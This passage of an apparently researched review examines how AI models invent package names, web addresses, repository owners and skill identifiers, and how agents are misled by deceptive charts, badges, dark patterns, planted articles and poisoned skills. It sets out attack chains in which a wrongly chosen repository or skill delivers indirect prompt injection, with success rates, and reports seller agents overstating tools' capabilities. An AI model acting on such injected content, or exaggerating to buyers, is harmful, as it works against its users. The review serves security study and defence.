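In 2024, models invented package names more often in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%). This held for all 14 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in both languages. In 2026, all five models invented names more often in Python, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points of mentions. Churilov argues that newer models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming style, whereas Python packages mix several styles and often have a different name from the module inside them. On this account, Python gives a model more ways to form a plausible but wrong name. The gap remains after Churilov removes import names, so confusion between modules and packages is not the whole cause.

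The change of method could also be responsible, and a second reversal, which Churilov does not discuss, makes this more plausible. In the 2024 data, Stack Overflow questions led to higher rates than machine-written tasks in 29 of 30 combinations of model and language. In 2026, the machine-written tasks led to higher rates for every model. Many Stack Overflow questions need no extra package, and a model that has to name one anyway is likely to get it wrong. Churilov avoided this problem by reading the names from the code. The newer models may also have seen many of the Stack Overflow questions and their answers in training. Running the 2024 method on the newer models would show how much of each reversal comes from the models rather than the change of method.

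### Small models and leading questions

Churilov limits the finding to leading models and expects that smaller ones still in use may have rates like those of 2024. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), by Krishna and colleagues, is consistent with this expectation. Djire and colleagues summarise it as finding that the rate depends on the model's size, the programming language and how specific the prompt is. Churilov reports that the study's rates were similar to those of the 2024 baseline for models that were comparable or tested in both studies.

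The programming language can make a large difference to how often small models invent packages. Go identifies packages by web address instead of a short name in a central registry. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested small coding models on Go and found that more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave for packages did not exist. The models had learned that Go packages are usually hosted on GitHub, and they made up the rest of the address.

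The way someone asks can matter even more. Raj and Sahu divided their 300 prompts by difficulty. Their tool never gave up on ordinary data-engineering tasks, but it gave up on 73% of the prompts designed to elicit invented names. When Djire and colleagues put fabricated package names into their prompts, the rate rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached between 81% and 95%. Unlike the studies above, these prompts test whether a model will go along with a name the user made up. This happens in practice, for instance when someone half remembers a package, but an attacker who waits for innocent requests can't count on it.

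The number of distinct invented names also depends on how extensively researchers test the models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends this research to Rust, describes HFUZZER, an automated testing tool that varied its prompts and triggered more distinct inventions than an earlier tool. A total such as 205,474 therefore depends partly on how many models and prompts the researchers used.

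### Newer models, and agents that can search

The newest model in Churilov's study came out in March 2026, and two of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, are smaller models sold as cheaper alternatives. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and ran the Claude models without extended thinking. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. None of the models could look anything up. The study collected only one answer per prompt, so the finding that 43% of invented names recur every time a prompt is repeated still comes from tests of 2024 models.

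The available tests of somewhat more capable models measure things other than invented package names. Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing dependencies, asked models which version of a package to upgrade to. Its *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of 36,870 recommendations named a version that did not exist. Its *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* identifies the model behind those recommendations as GPT-5 and extends the test to others, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Compare the Cloud, the newer models still hallucinated in about one recommendation in 16, and they more often advised changing nothing. Invented versions waste time, but they are of little use to an attacker, who normally can't publish a new version of somebody else's package.

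In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, on 30 package names that other models were known to invent. The models accepted between 0% and 87% of the names, and a small coding model that runs on a home computer did worst. This is weak evidence because each model was tested on only 30 names and Rubino has a product to promote, but other studies also found that small models make this error much more often.

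Agents that can search should invent fewer names, since they can look for a package before naming it. The most direct test is Park's *Slopsquatting*, from the security company Trend Micro. Park had a model write 100 web-development tasks and gave them to ordinary models. He then ran the ten tasks that produced the most invented names on the spring 2025 versions of three coding tools, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the ordinary models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live web search and up-to-date documentation, invented the fewest but still made some up.

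The halving is hard to interpret. Park chose the tasks on which the ordinary models had done worst. Some of those errors would have been bad luck, so even rerunning the same models might have produced fewer. The tasks were also unusual because they asked for the latest libraries, often less than a year old, and several named libraries that don't seem to exist. In the five runs that Park prints in full, the tools used 11 packages that he could not find, and at least eight of those names came from the task itself. Mostly, the tools failed to tell the user that a requested library wasn't there.

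In everyday work, agents may seldom need to name a new package. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 sets of code changes that agents had submitted to software projects. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, or about 350 cases. They did not look for invented names. But if agents usually work with packages that a project already has, they should invent names much less often per task than a chatbot that starts each program from scratch, even if they are no better at recalling names.

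## How often models invent web addresses, repositories and skills

Models invent web addresses as well as packages. The security firm Netcraft asked models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using the plain wording of a user who has lost a bookmark (*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, 2025). Over several rounds, the models named 97 different domains. Of these, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or empty. The models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands, probably because less about these institutions appears in training data.

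Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, so it doesn't support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. If ten people ask for a bank's login page, and nine get the right address and one gets an invented one, 10% of the answers are wrong but half of the distinct addresses are. Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and removal services, does not report how often each domain came up. Its 28 inactive domains also include parked ones, which an attacker would have to buy from their current owners.

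### A test built to provoke inventions

The largest count comes from Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and the post lists the company's products against this threat before the findings. The researchers had an automated agent study 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts about them. They gave the prompts to two small, cheap models from April and June 2025, at three temperature settings, and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. Of these, 37.28% led nowhere, and security databases already listed 0.61% as malicious.

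Ordinary users would see far fewer dead addresses than Unit 42 did, because it designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, such as their tendency to accept false premises, and left out every answer in which the model gave no address or said it did not know. Like Netcraft, it also counted each distinct address only once, even if a model gave the same correct address a thousand times.

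On the same prompts, 44.6% of one model's addresses led nowhere, compared with 27.5% of the other's. The rate was 43.10% at the most random setting, 32.52% at the middle one and still 34.64% at the most predictable one, so an invented address, like an invented package name, is often the model's most probable answer.

Unit 42's figures for how many domains an attacker could register are inconsistent. An attacker can register an unclaimed domain but can't add a subdomain or page to a domain that someone else owns. Unit 42 reports that 49.7% of the 809,455 dead addresses have an invented page on a registered domain and 39.5% have an invented subdomain of one. In the remaining 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, the model invented the whole domain. Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains among the dead addresses, but 87,630 addresses can't contain that many because each has only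 one domain.

The post does not explain the difference. It says only that the researchers extracted the parent domain from each address and kept the unregistered domains. The most likely explanation is that they sorted the addresses by form and counted a domain as wholly invented only if the address had no subdomain or page attached. In the post's main case study, nobody had registered the domain when the models produced it, but the addresses the post lists for it all have subdomains, and some also have pages. Unit 42 also says it tested addresses by looking up the domain name. That test ignores the page, so an invented page on a working site should not have counted as dead.

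If this explanation is right, the 250,000 figure may be correct, and the claim that nine in ten dead addresses are on registered domains is wrong. If the breakdown is right instead, attackers could register at most 87,630 domains, or about 96 per brand instead of 274. The figures for the two models are consistent with the totals, so the problem seems to be what the categories mean, not the arithmetic.

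An attacker also needs models to invent the same names repeatedly. Unit 42 describes ways to measure this repetition across temperature settings and models, but gives examples instead of overall rates. It also reports a few invented domains that criminals later used for phishing.

The 13,229 addresses already listed as malicious were in use before the test, so they are a different problem. The post does not separate addresses that the models remembered from ones that they made up and an attacker happened to own. Models do remember malicious addresses. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) found them in 4.24% of the code that four models wrote for prompts based on known scam sites.

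### Links in everyday answers

Real conversations contain far fewer bad links. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They classed a link as probably invented if the server reported the page missing and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had no copy. Among links that the chatbots took from search results, the share classed as probably invented was 2.00% for ChatGPT, 1.73% for DeepSeek, 1.11% for Claude and 0.26% for Grok.

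Many of these links probably once led to real pages. If a search engine returned a link, the page presumably existed at some point and may have vanished before anyone archived it. Links that ChatGPT supplied without finding them in a search failed the test less often (87 of 8,930, or 0.97%), possibly because they mostly pointed to very well-known sites, above all Wikipedia.

The method also misses unregistered domains, which matter most to an attacker. A server has to respond before it can report a page missing, so links reported missing are on domains that somebody already owns. An unregistered domain gives no response, and Amani and colleagues put failed connections in an "unknown" category with sites that block automated visitors. That category holds 8% to 10% of the links from search results. Probably few of these links are on unregistered domains. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026),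 in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, opened 600 similar unknown cases in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked.

Rao and colleagues found more bad links in answers to demanding research questions. Across ten systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had never been archived. Their count includes failed connections, so it covers unregistered domains as well as missing pages, but they do not separate the two.

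"Deep research" agents, which write long reports from many searches, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But only two such agents were tested, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of their links. Its rate was 13.3%, while OpenAI's was 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent may blend the addresses of pages it has read into new ones, but they could not check this.

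### Outside components in generated code

Li and Gao checked whether the domains that models invent when answering ordinary programming questions were for sale, so their study comes closest to measuring what an attacker could take over. They gave 439,138 prompts built from Stack Overflow questions to four models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. On average, 1.67% to 3.35% of the domains in the models' code were open to takeover, depending on the model. Some of these domains had once been real. For example, GPT-4o-mini referred to the former site of a JavaScript library, whose domain had expired and was for sale, although people still downloaded the library 433 times a week.

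The rate of invented domains also depended on how the user asked. The smaller Llama model invented 0.32% of domains when asked the plain question, but 4.58% when the prompt told it to name a package.

GitHub accounts were nonexistent more often than domains, in 5.83% to 18.04% of cases. Build-service plugins had the highest rates, with 70.29% to 95.95% not found. Rates this high probably count each distinct plugin once, because most build files use the same few standard plugins, which models have seen many times. An attacker could have registered between 15.44% and 35.35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins. Registering one account could exploit many mistakes, since the smaller Llama model attributed 26 different plugins to a single nonexistent account. Renamed accounts were less of a danger. Li and Gao found a few plugins that had moved to a new account, but in every case somebody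 still held the old name.

The four models rarely invented the same things. The average overlap was 0.62% for packages, 0.98% for GitHub accounts and 0.70% for domains, though for packages it rose to 6.02% between the GPT models and 11.13% between the Llama models. Based on these figures, an attacker would have to study each model separately. However, Churilov's later finding of 104 package names that models from five companies all invent and some of the evidence on repositories suggest otherwise.

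### Why new repositories are the weak point

A repository is a project's collection of files, and its address on GitHub consists of the owner's account name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name. If a user asks an assistant to download a project by that name alone, the model has to supply the owner's name, which is often unrelated to the project's.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied how an attacker could exploit models' wrong guesses, a technique they call adversarial hallusquatting. They asked six models from 2025 for the command to download each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. Ten were from 2025 and had recently been popular on GitHub, and the other five were famous ones from 2013 to 2018. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the recent repositories and 0.9% of the time for the old ones.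 In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, the model never gave the right owner. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was still wrong 72.3% of the time for the recent repositories.

The likely reason is that a model can only recall an owner that appeared in its training data. Many web pages link to a famous old repository, and each link includes the owner's name, but a project that appeared after the training cutoff is not in the data. Spira and colleagues report that the only recent repositories that models got right predated the model's training cutoff.

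This timing helps attackers, because a new project may attract the most requests when models have the least training data about it. Training a newer model doesn't solve the problem. A model trained in 2026 may have learned about the ten projects from 2025, but it will have to guess the owners of projects that become popular after its cutoff.

The two groups differ in popularity as well as age. The old repositories are among the most popular on GitHub, with between 184,000 and 343,000 stars (users' marks of approval), while the recent ones have at most 51,000. Models might also have a high error rate on old but obscure projects, as they did on smaller banks in Netcraft's test. The comparison therefore shows how models perform at two extremes, but gives little evidence about the many projects in between.

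An attacker cannot use many of the wrong answers. In 34% to 64% of cases, depending on the model, the wrong owner was someone else's real GitHub account. In others, the model gave a placeholder such as "username". Only 27% of the answers about recent repositories named an account that was available to register, and the rate for individual repositories ranged from 2.8% to 58%.

Some errors are also more predictable than others. In 26 of the 60 combinations, the model gave the same answer more than half the time, but in others it gave as many as 91 different addresses. Of 1,616 distinct addresses, only 18 that an attacker could have registered were shared by two or more models. Li and Gao found a similarly low overlap. But a few of the shared addresses came up very often, so an attacker can still find one name that works against several models even when the models share few names.

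### What happens when the assistant searches

Those tests measured what the models remembered, but a coding assistant built on the same kind of model can look the repository up. In one set of tests, the coding assistant Cursor CLI named the right repository in 93.4% of the 939 runs in which it searched the web first, and the wrong one in 99.1% of the 442 runs in which it didn't.

How often the assistant searches depends on the model. On the ten recent repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs, and four other models were wrong in 1.5% to 8% of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and was wrong in 71.5%. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of runs. It produced a usable address in just over half of all runs, and 82% of those addresses were wrong.

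The wording of the request can matter as much as the model. When Spira and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to download a repository, it searched in 99% of runs and was wrong in 12%. When they asked it to print the command instead, it searched in 2% and was wrong in 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, searched more often when they asked for the command. Users are unlikely to know that such a small change affects whether the assistant checks its answer. Searching did not always help. For one repository with a name similar to another product's, the models were wrong in about half of the runs even when they searched nearly every time.

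### Skills for personal assistants

A skill is an add-on, made of instructions or code, that an assistant can install from a marketplace. Spira and colleagues studied ClawHub, which offers more than 56,000 skills for the open-source assistant OpenClaw and related assistants. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for installation, and the two can differ a lot. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

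In 127 of 140 runs (91%), OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on an identifier that did not belong to any genuine skill and that an attacker could have registered. This rate does not describe the whole marketplace, because the team chose the 14 skills for names that fit two patterns that had already confused assistants. A person carried out each run by hand, ten per skill. The team also registered the wrong identifiers for the experiments and published harmless copies of the real skills under them. If those copies were online during the runs, the assistant's searches may have found them, which would make the rate too high.

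Being well known protected repositories from such errors, but not skills. One of the 14 skills is the second most downloaded on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations. Four models tried to install it ten times each, and none chose the right identifier. In 38 of the 40 attempts, they chose the same wrong one, which nobody had registered. Spira and colleagues trace this error to the way models read ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant loads with each request. A clearer guide might therefore correct the error, but more training data would not necessarily do so.

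### From a wrong name to a full attack

Spira and colleagues also tested whether a wrong name could give an attacker control of a user's assistant. In this attack, the assistant first picks the wrong repository or skill on its own and downloads what the attacker has placed there. The downloaded material then gets the assistant to act against its user. This second step is indirect prompt injection, so only the first belongs with the attacks that exploit a model's own mistakes.

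The table separates the two. A range in the last column means the team tried two kinds of attack, one that ran a program and one that misused the assistant's own tools.

| Assistant and model | Runs per attack | Downloaded the planted item | Full attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | 20 | 7 | 20% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 20 | 17 | 30% |
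| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 20 | 10 | 20–35% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 20 | 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 | 10 | 40–100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 each | 10 each | 100% |

The full attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs against coding assistants and 40% to 100% against personal assistants. The first half alone succeeded more often, in 35% to 100% of runs against coding assistants and 80% to 100% against personal assistants. For example, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex installed the wrong skill every time, but it inspected the skill's files before running them and sometimes refused to run them, so the attack that ran a program succeeded in only 40% of cases.

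The percentages are imprecise because there were so few runs. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 42%, and ten in ten with any rate above about 72%. For the personal assistants, the team ran the second half of the attack separately on its own machine and multiplied the success rates of the two halves, so nobody observed a whole attack.

All the runs with coding assistants used the same repository, which favoured the attacker because one wrong address made up more than half of the models' answers about it on average. For the ten recent repositories in the earlier test, the most common answer, right or wrong, made up at most 35%. An attacker who chose one of those would probably succeed less often.

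Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues informed did not treat the problem as theirs to fix. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from AI tools that trust what they download. Anthropic replied that its bug bounty programme excludes hallucinations and that the assistants were other companies' products. Cursor compared the attack to a user asking for an untrusted repository, although in the tests the user wanted the genuine repository and the assistant chose the untrusted one. Google passed the report to a product team.

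ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers put users at risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. It added that an attacker who registered an identifier would still have to get a malicious skill past its automated security checks. The study did not test those checks, since every skill the team published on ClawHub was harmless.

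## Experiments with misleading pages, product listings and decoy files

Researchers can count the names a model invents without changing its surroundings. To measure errors that come from misplaced trust, they have to build a false version of the surroundings and compare an agent's behavior there with its behavior in a true version. Agents also fail at ordinary tasks when nobody deceives them, and without the comparison an experimenter would blame those failures on the deception.

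In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) made 140 pairs of small websites. On each site, an agent reads a chart and submits a form with its choice, such as which region should get priority. The two sites in a pair differ only in the chart. One chart is sound and the other is misleading, though a careful reader could still work out the right answer from it. The form offers the right option, the option that the misleading chart suggests, and an irrelevant one.

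The reported percentages for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| | Right with misleading chart | Wrong with misleading chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with sound chart | 48 | 69 | 117 |
| Wrong with sound chart | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 51 | 89 | 140 |

GPT-5.5 failed 23 tasks (16%) with the unaltered charts. With the misleading charts it failed 89, including 69 that it got right with the unaltered ones. In 63 of those 69, it chose the option that the misleading chart favored. Chance explains little of the increase, because only three tasks changed from wrong to right.

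Across 13 models, the average success rate fell from 77.4% to 43.2% when misleading charts replaced sound ones. Of the 689 failures on tasks that a model had solved with the sound chart, 616 (89%) were the intended mistake. This matters because an attacker usually wants a particular outcome, not just a confused agent. For six models, a general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate only from 40.8% to 45.6%. Li and colleagues started with 508 misleading charts and discarded those that seemed unlikely to cause a wrong action, so the drop describes charts on which a decision depends.

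### Shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied what sways an agent that chooses between products. Their mock shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent picked one for a typical customer. In each trial they varied the prices, ratings and review counts, shuffled the positions, and assigned badges at random, so a product's position and badge were unrelated to its quality.

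Agents also sometimes chose wrongly when nothing misled them. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time.

To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product j a score U<sub>j</sub>, which adds up the weights of its price, rating, position and badges. The probability that the agent chooses the product is

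P(j) = exp(U<sub>j</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(U<sub>k</sub>),

where the sum covers all eight products. Adding a badge with weight β multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(β). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge "Overall Pick" has a weight of 1.897 and multiplies the odds by 6.7. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent otherwise chooses 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
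|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and five to six times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. But the preferred position varies between models, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller who exploits one model's preference may therefore lose the advantage at the next release.

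An agent can reasonably prefer a recommended product, and these agents could not know that the badges were random. The experiment shows how much a seller could gain from a false badge, but in many shops only the platform can award one. Sellers control their own descriptions, however. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while the most successful one added 23.6 points. *CAVEAT* (2026) also uses only legal forms of pressure, with sponsored placement, deal labels and badges but no fabricated reviews.

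*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested outright lies in a simulated market from Microsoft, where agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants and contractors. In separate conditions, one business claimed awards it had not won, made up customers and reviews, or warned of food poisoning at its competitors. In the control, it described itself honestly. The lies had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were more vulnerable, and false awards and popularity claims increased what the open models paid the lying business. With at most three payments in each of five runs, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

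All the models also favored the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. They rarely or never accepted the third. This does the customer no harm if the offers are equally good, but a dishonest seller with a poor offer could win business without lying, just by replying fastest.

A model may recognise a false claim and still favour the product that benefits from it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 was ranking beauty products and a search returned a planted page about a dangerous ingredient that doesn't exist. The model called the page fabricated and said it would disregard the claim. It still ranked a product second when the listing said it was free of the ingredient, compared with fifth when the listing didn't say so. A single ranking can vary by chance, so the case is only a reason not to treat a model's statement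 that it will disregard a claim as proof that the claim had no effect.

Exaggeration can also arise without a dishonest seller. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents selling software tools were told only to compete, and they began to overstate what the tools could do. When one particular model was the seller, the claims became so detached from the evidence that buyers ended up choosing tools by their position in the list.

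### Deceptive web design

Some websites also use dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into something they did not want, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Two studies from late 2025 tested agents on dark patterns and reached different conclusions.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 archived from real ones. Each artificial page had a control version without its dark pattern. On the control pages, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never took the unwanted action. With the dark pattern, they took it in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. On the real pages, which had no control versions, agents took the unwanted action in 55% to 71% of attempts and people in 33%.

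*SusBench* (2025) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites. Five agents avoided them in 62% to 68% of cases, and 29 people did so in 67.5%. The overall difference between agents and people was not statistically significant.

People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both studies, but the agents' results differed. GPT-5, for example, fell for 32% of the dark patterns in SusBench and 71% of those on DECEPTICON's artificial pages. One reason may be that Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each artificial task and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid, although they did this only once per task.

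The tasks also differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. Agents and people resisted fake signs of popularity 93% of the time in SusBench, but such signs worked on agents in 60% to 94% of attempts in DECEPTICON. SusBench's example places the popularity claim next to a free trial that nobody asked for, so an agent can decline the trial. DECEPTICON includes open-ended requests, such as buying the best air fryer, for which popularity looks like relevant evidence.

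What an agent can see of a page also affects how often it is misled. In SusBench, two agents that saw only screenshots clicked on disguised advertisements in 16% of cases. Two others clicked on them in more than half of cases. These ran on Browser Use, a program that also reads a page's code and draws boxes around its buttons. In some cases the box left out the small word "Advertisement" above the button. Pop-ups were easier for the Browser Use agents to handle, probably because the boxes also marked close buttons that were hard to see.

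In SusBench, agents and people both did worst with hidden information, which they avoided in only 11% of cases, and preselected options, which they avoided in 29%. The first figure needs care because SusBench counts a failure whenever the visitor never clicks on the text that reveals an extra fee, even though a visitor who overlooked the fee might have accepted it anyway.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) extends this work with pop-ups that a language model tailors to the user's goal and with items in the shopping cart that the agent did not add. Some pop-ups tell the visitor to click, which is close to a command. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents' readiness to follow instructions partly explains their results. If so, training agents to ignore orders from web pages might also help against some dark patterns, though it wouldn't make them notice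 a pre-ticked box.

### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents can recognise a false source when true ones are available. They generated 15,476 articles on 77 websites about people, companies and events that don't exist, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They also removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. The agents could search and read almost without limit. In the altered condition, the first search returned an extra article at the top of the results, written for that question and supported by invented statistics, studies or quotations.

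GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the 587 questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it. By design, 43% of the websites were unreliable, which may partly explain the errors it made without the false article. The agents seldom searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. All six models came from OpenAI, and GPT-5 was the newest.

The experiment assumes that the attacker's page already ranks at the top of the search results. How hard it is to get a page there depends partly on the search system. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) reports 19% exposure to false documents with BM25, a common method that ranks documents by matching words. Ranking with a language model gave more protection but cost much more to run. A company's internal document collection may be easier to corrupt than the web if any employee can add a page,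 because a false page there competes with far fewer others.

### From staged pages to live ones

The expected number of victims is N × p × r × a × (1 − c). These experiments measure roughly p × a, which is how often an agent errs and acts on the error. They set r to 1 by placing the false article, badge or chart where the agent will see it. They don't measure N, the number of agents that would encounter such a thing in a year, so a 70% success rate in the laboratory could mean very few victims or a great many.

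Most of the experiments also remove the checks that c stands for, such as a user who confirms a purchase or a bank that blocks a payment. In SusBench, OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for permission, and the researchers had a small model answer yes. A real user might have looked at the page then and refused. The researchers also ran OpenAI's model in sample software because they had no access to the commercial version, which may behave differently.

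Other simplifications make the staged attacker weaker than a real one. Most of the experiments fix the deception in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what works and try again. In the Magentic Marketplace, neither buyers nor sellers learned from earlier transactions. Learning could help a dishonest seller refine a lie, but it could also help buyers avoid that seller.

### Decoys for AI attackers

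Defenders can exploit the same errors when the agent is the intruder. Language models with suitable tools can break into vulnerable websites without a person directing each step, and security researchers have begun to plant decoys for them. The basic method is much older. A honeypot is a computer or service with no real use, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. A honeytoken is a password or file that works the same way.

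*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) adapts decoys to language models. Its defences hide real assets behind misdirection, plant honeytokens made specifically for these models and trap agents in loops. They are designed to exploit models' biases, their limited memory and the way they divide text into pieces. The *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) lists 11 practice machines, of the kind used in hacking competitions, on which the researchers tested the whole system.

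Some decoys give the intruder commands, which makes them a form of prompt injection. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), two teams introduced such honeypots in late 2024 to make attacking agents reveal or sabotage themselves, but developers increasingly train models to resist injected commands. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses only ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, without commands. A defender who installs decoys may also fix real weaknesses, and an attack may then fail because of the repairs. To isolate the decoys' effect, the study compares a system with only the repairs to one with both repairs and decoys. Few earlier studies had such a control.

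*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for two systems. AgentTrap places decoy addresses beside the vulnerable one, which reduced the attack success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare lures the intruder into a fake computer simulated by a language model. In three attempts at each of 15 tasks, no agent exploited the real target. With so few tasks, this result is still compatible with the defence having a true failure rate of up to about 20%.

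AgentTrap's reduction would be disappointing for a lock but might be enough for an alarm. A defender needs only one contact with a decoy to learn that an intruder is present. If an agent touches a decoy with probability q at each of n independent steps, the probability of at least one contact is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If an intruding agent has an independent 5% chance of triggering a decoy's alarm at each step, it has an 87% chance of triggering at least one alarm in 40 steps. But a dishonest seller needs the agent to make a specific mistake at the moment of purchase. The same tendency to err can therefore be more useful to a defender than to an attacker, as long as the intruder takes many steps and doesn't do the damage before the alarm.

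The largest comparison with people comes from *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. It compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 professional human attackers, and concludes that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons than it works on people. Decoys may lose some of their effect once attackers expect them. In one test that *Say Shibboleth* cites, an attacking agent identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described the signs of one, and in 19% when it did not.

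### A skill that steers the choice of package

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that falls between planting facts and giving commands. The attacker edits a skill for coding assistants so that the assistant prefers a package the attacker controls, then publishes the skill. When a user who has installed the skill later asks for an ordinary program, the assistant includes the attacker's package, although the user never mentioned it.

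The attack resembles planted content because the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from a plausible but false recommendation. But it is closer to a command than to a planted fact, because an assistant is supposed to follow the skills its user installs. The assistant obeys guidance that looks legitimate, whereas an agent that believes a false article has misjudged a source. The mistake may instead be the user's decision to trust the skill. The attack also differs from waiting for a model to invent a name, because the attacker chooses the name and creates the error.

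The experiments covered five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. With a harmless skill, the models invented a package in 0% to 32% of answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. With the attacker's optimised skill, they named the attacker's chosen package in 21% to 100%. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the first counts any invented package, and a model with a harmless skill would hardly ever name the attacker's choice by chance. The high rates are upper limits, because Liu and colleagues optimised these skills only for success and ignored whether a reviewer would notice the change. Some percentages imply that a model answered only about 30 questions.

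The models that invented the fewest packages were among the easiest to steer. The three code models invented packages in less than 4% of answers, but when a skill openly recommended the attacker's package, the largest of them named it in up to 87.5% of answers. The two general models named it in at most 20%. Recalling packages more accurately evidently doesn't protect a model from bad guidance, and following instructions well may make it more vulnerable.

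### Do more capable models err less?

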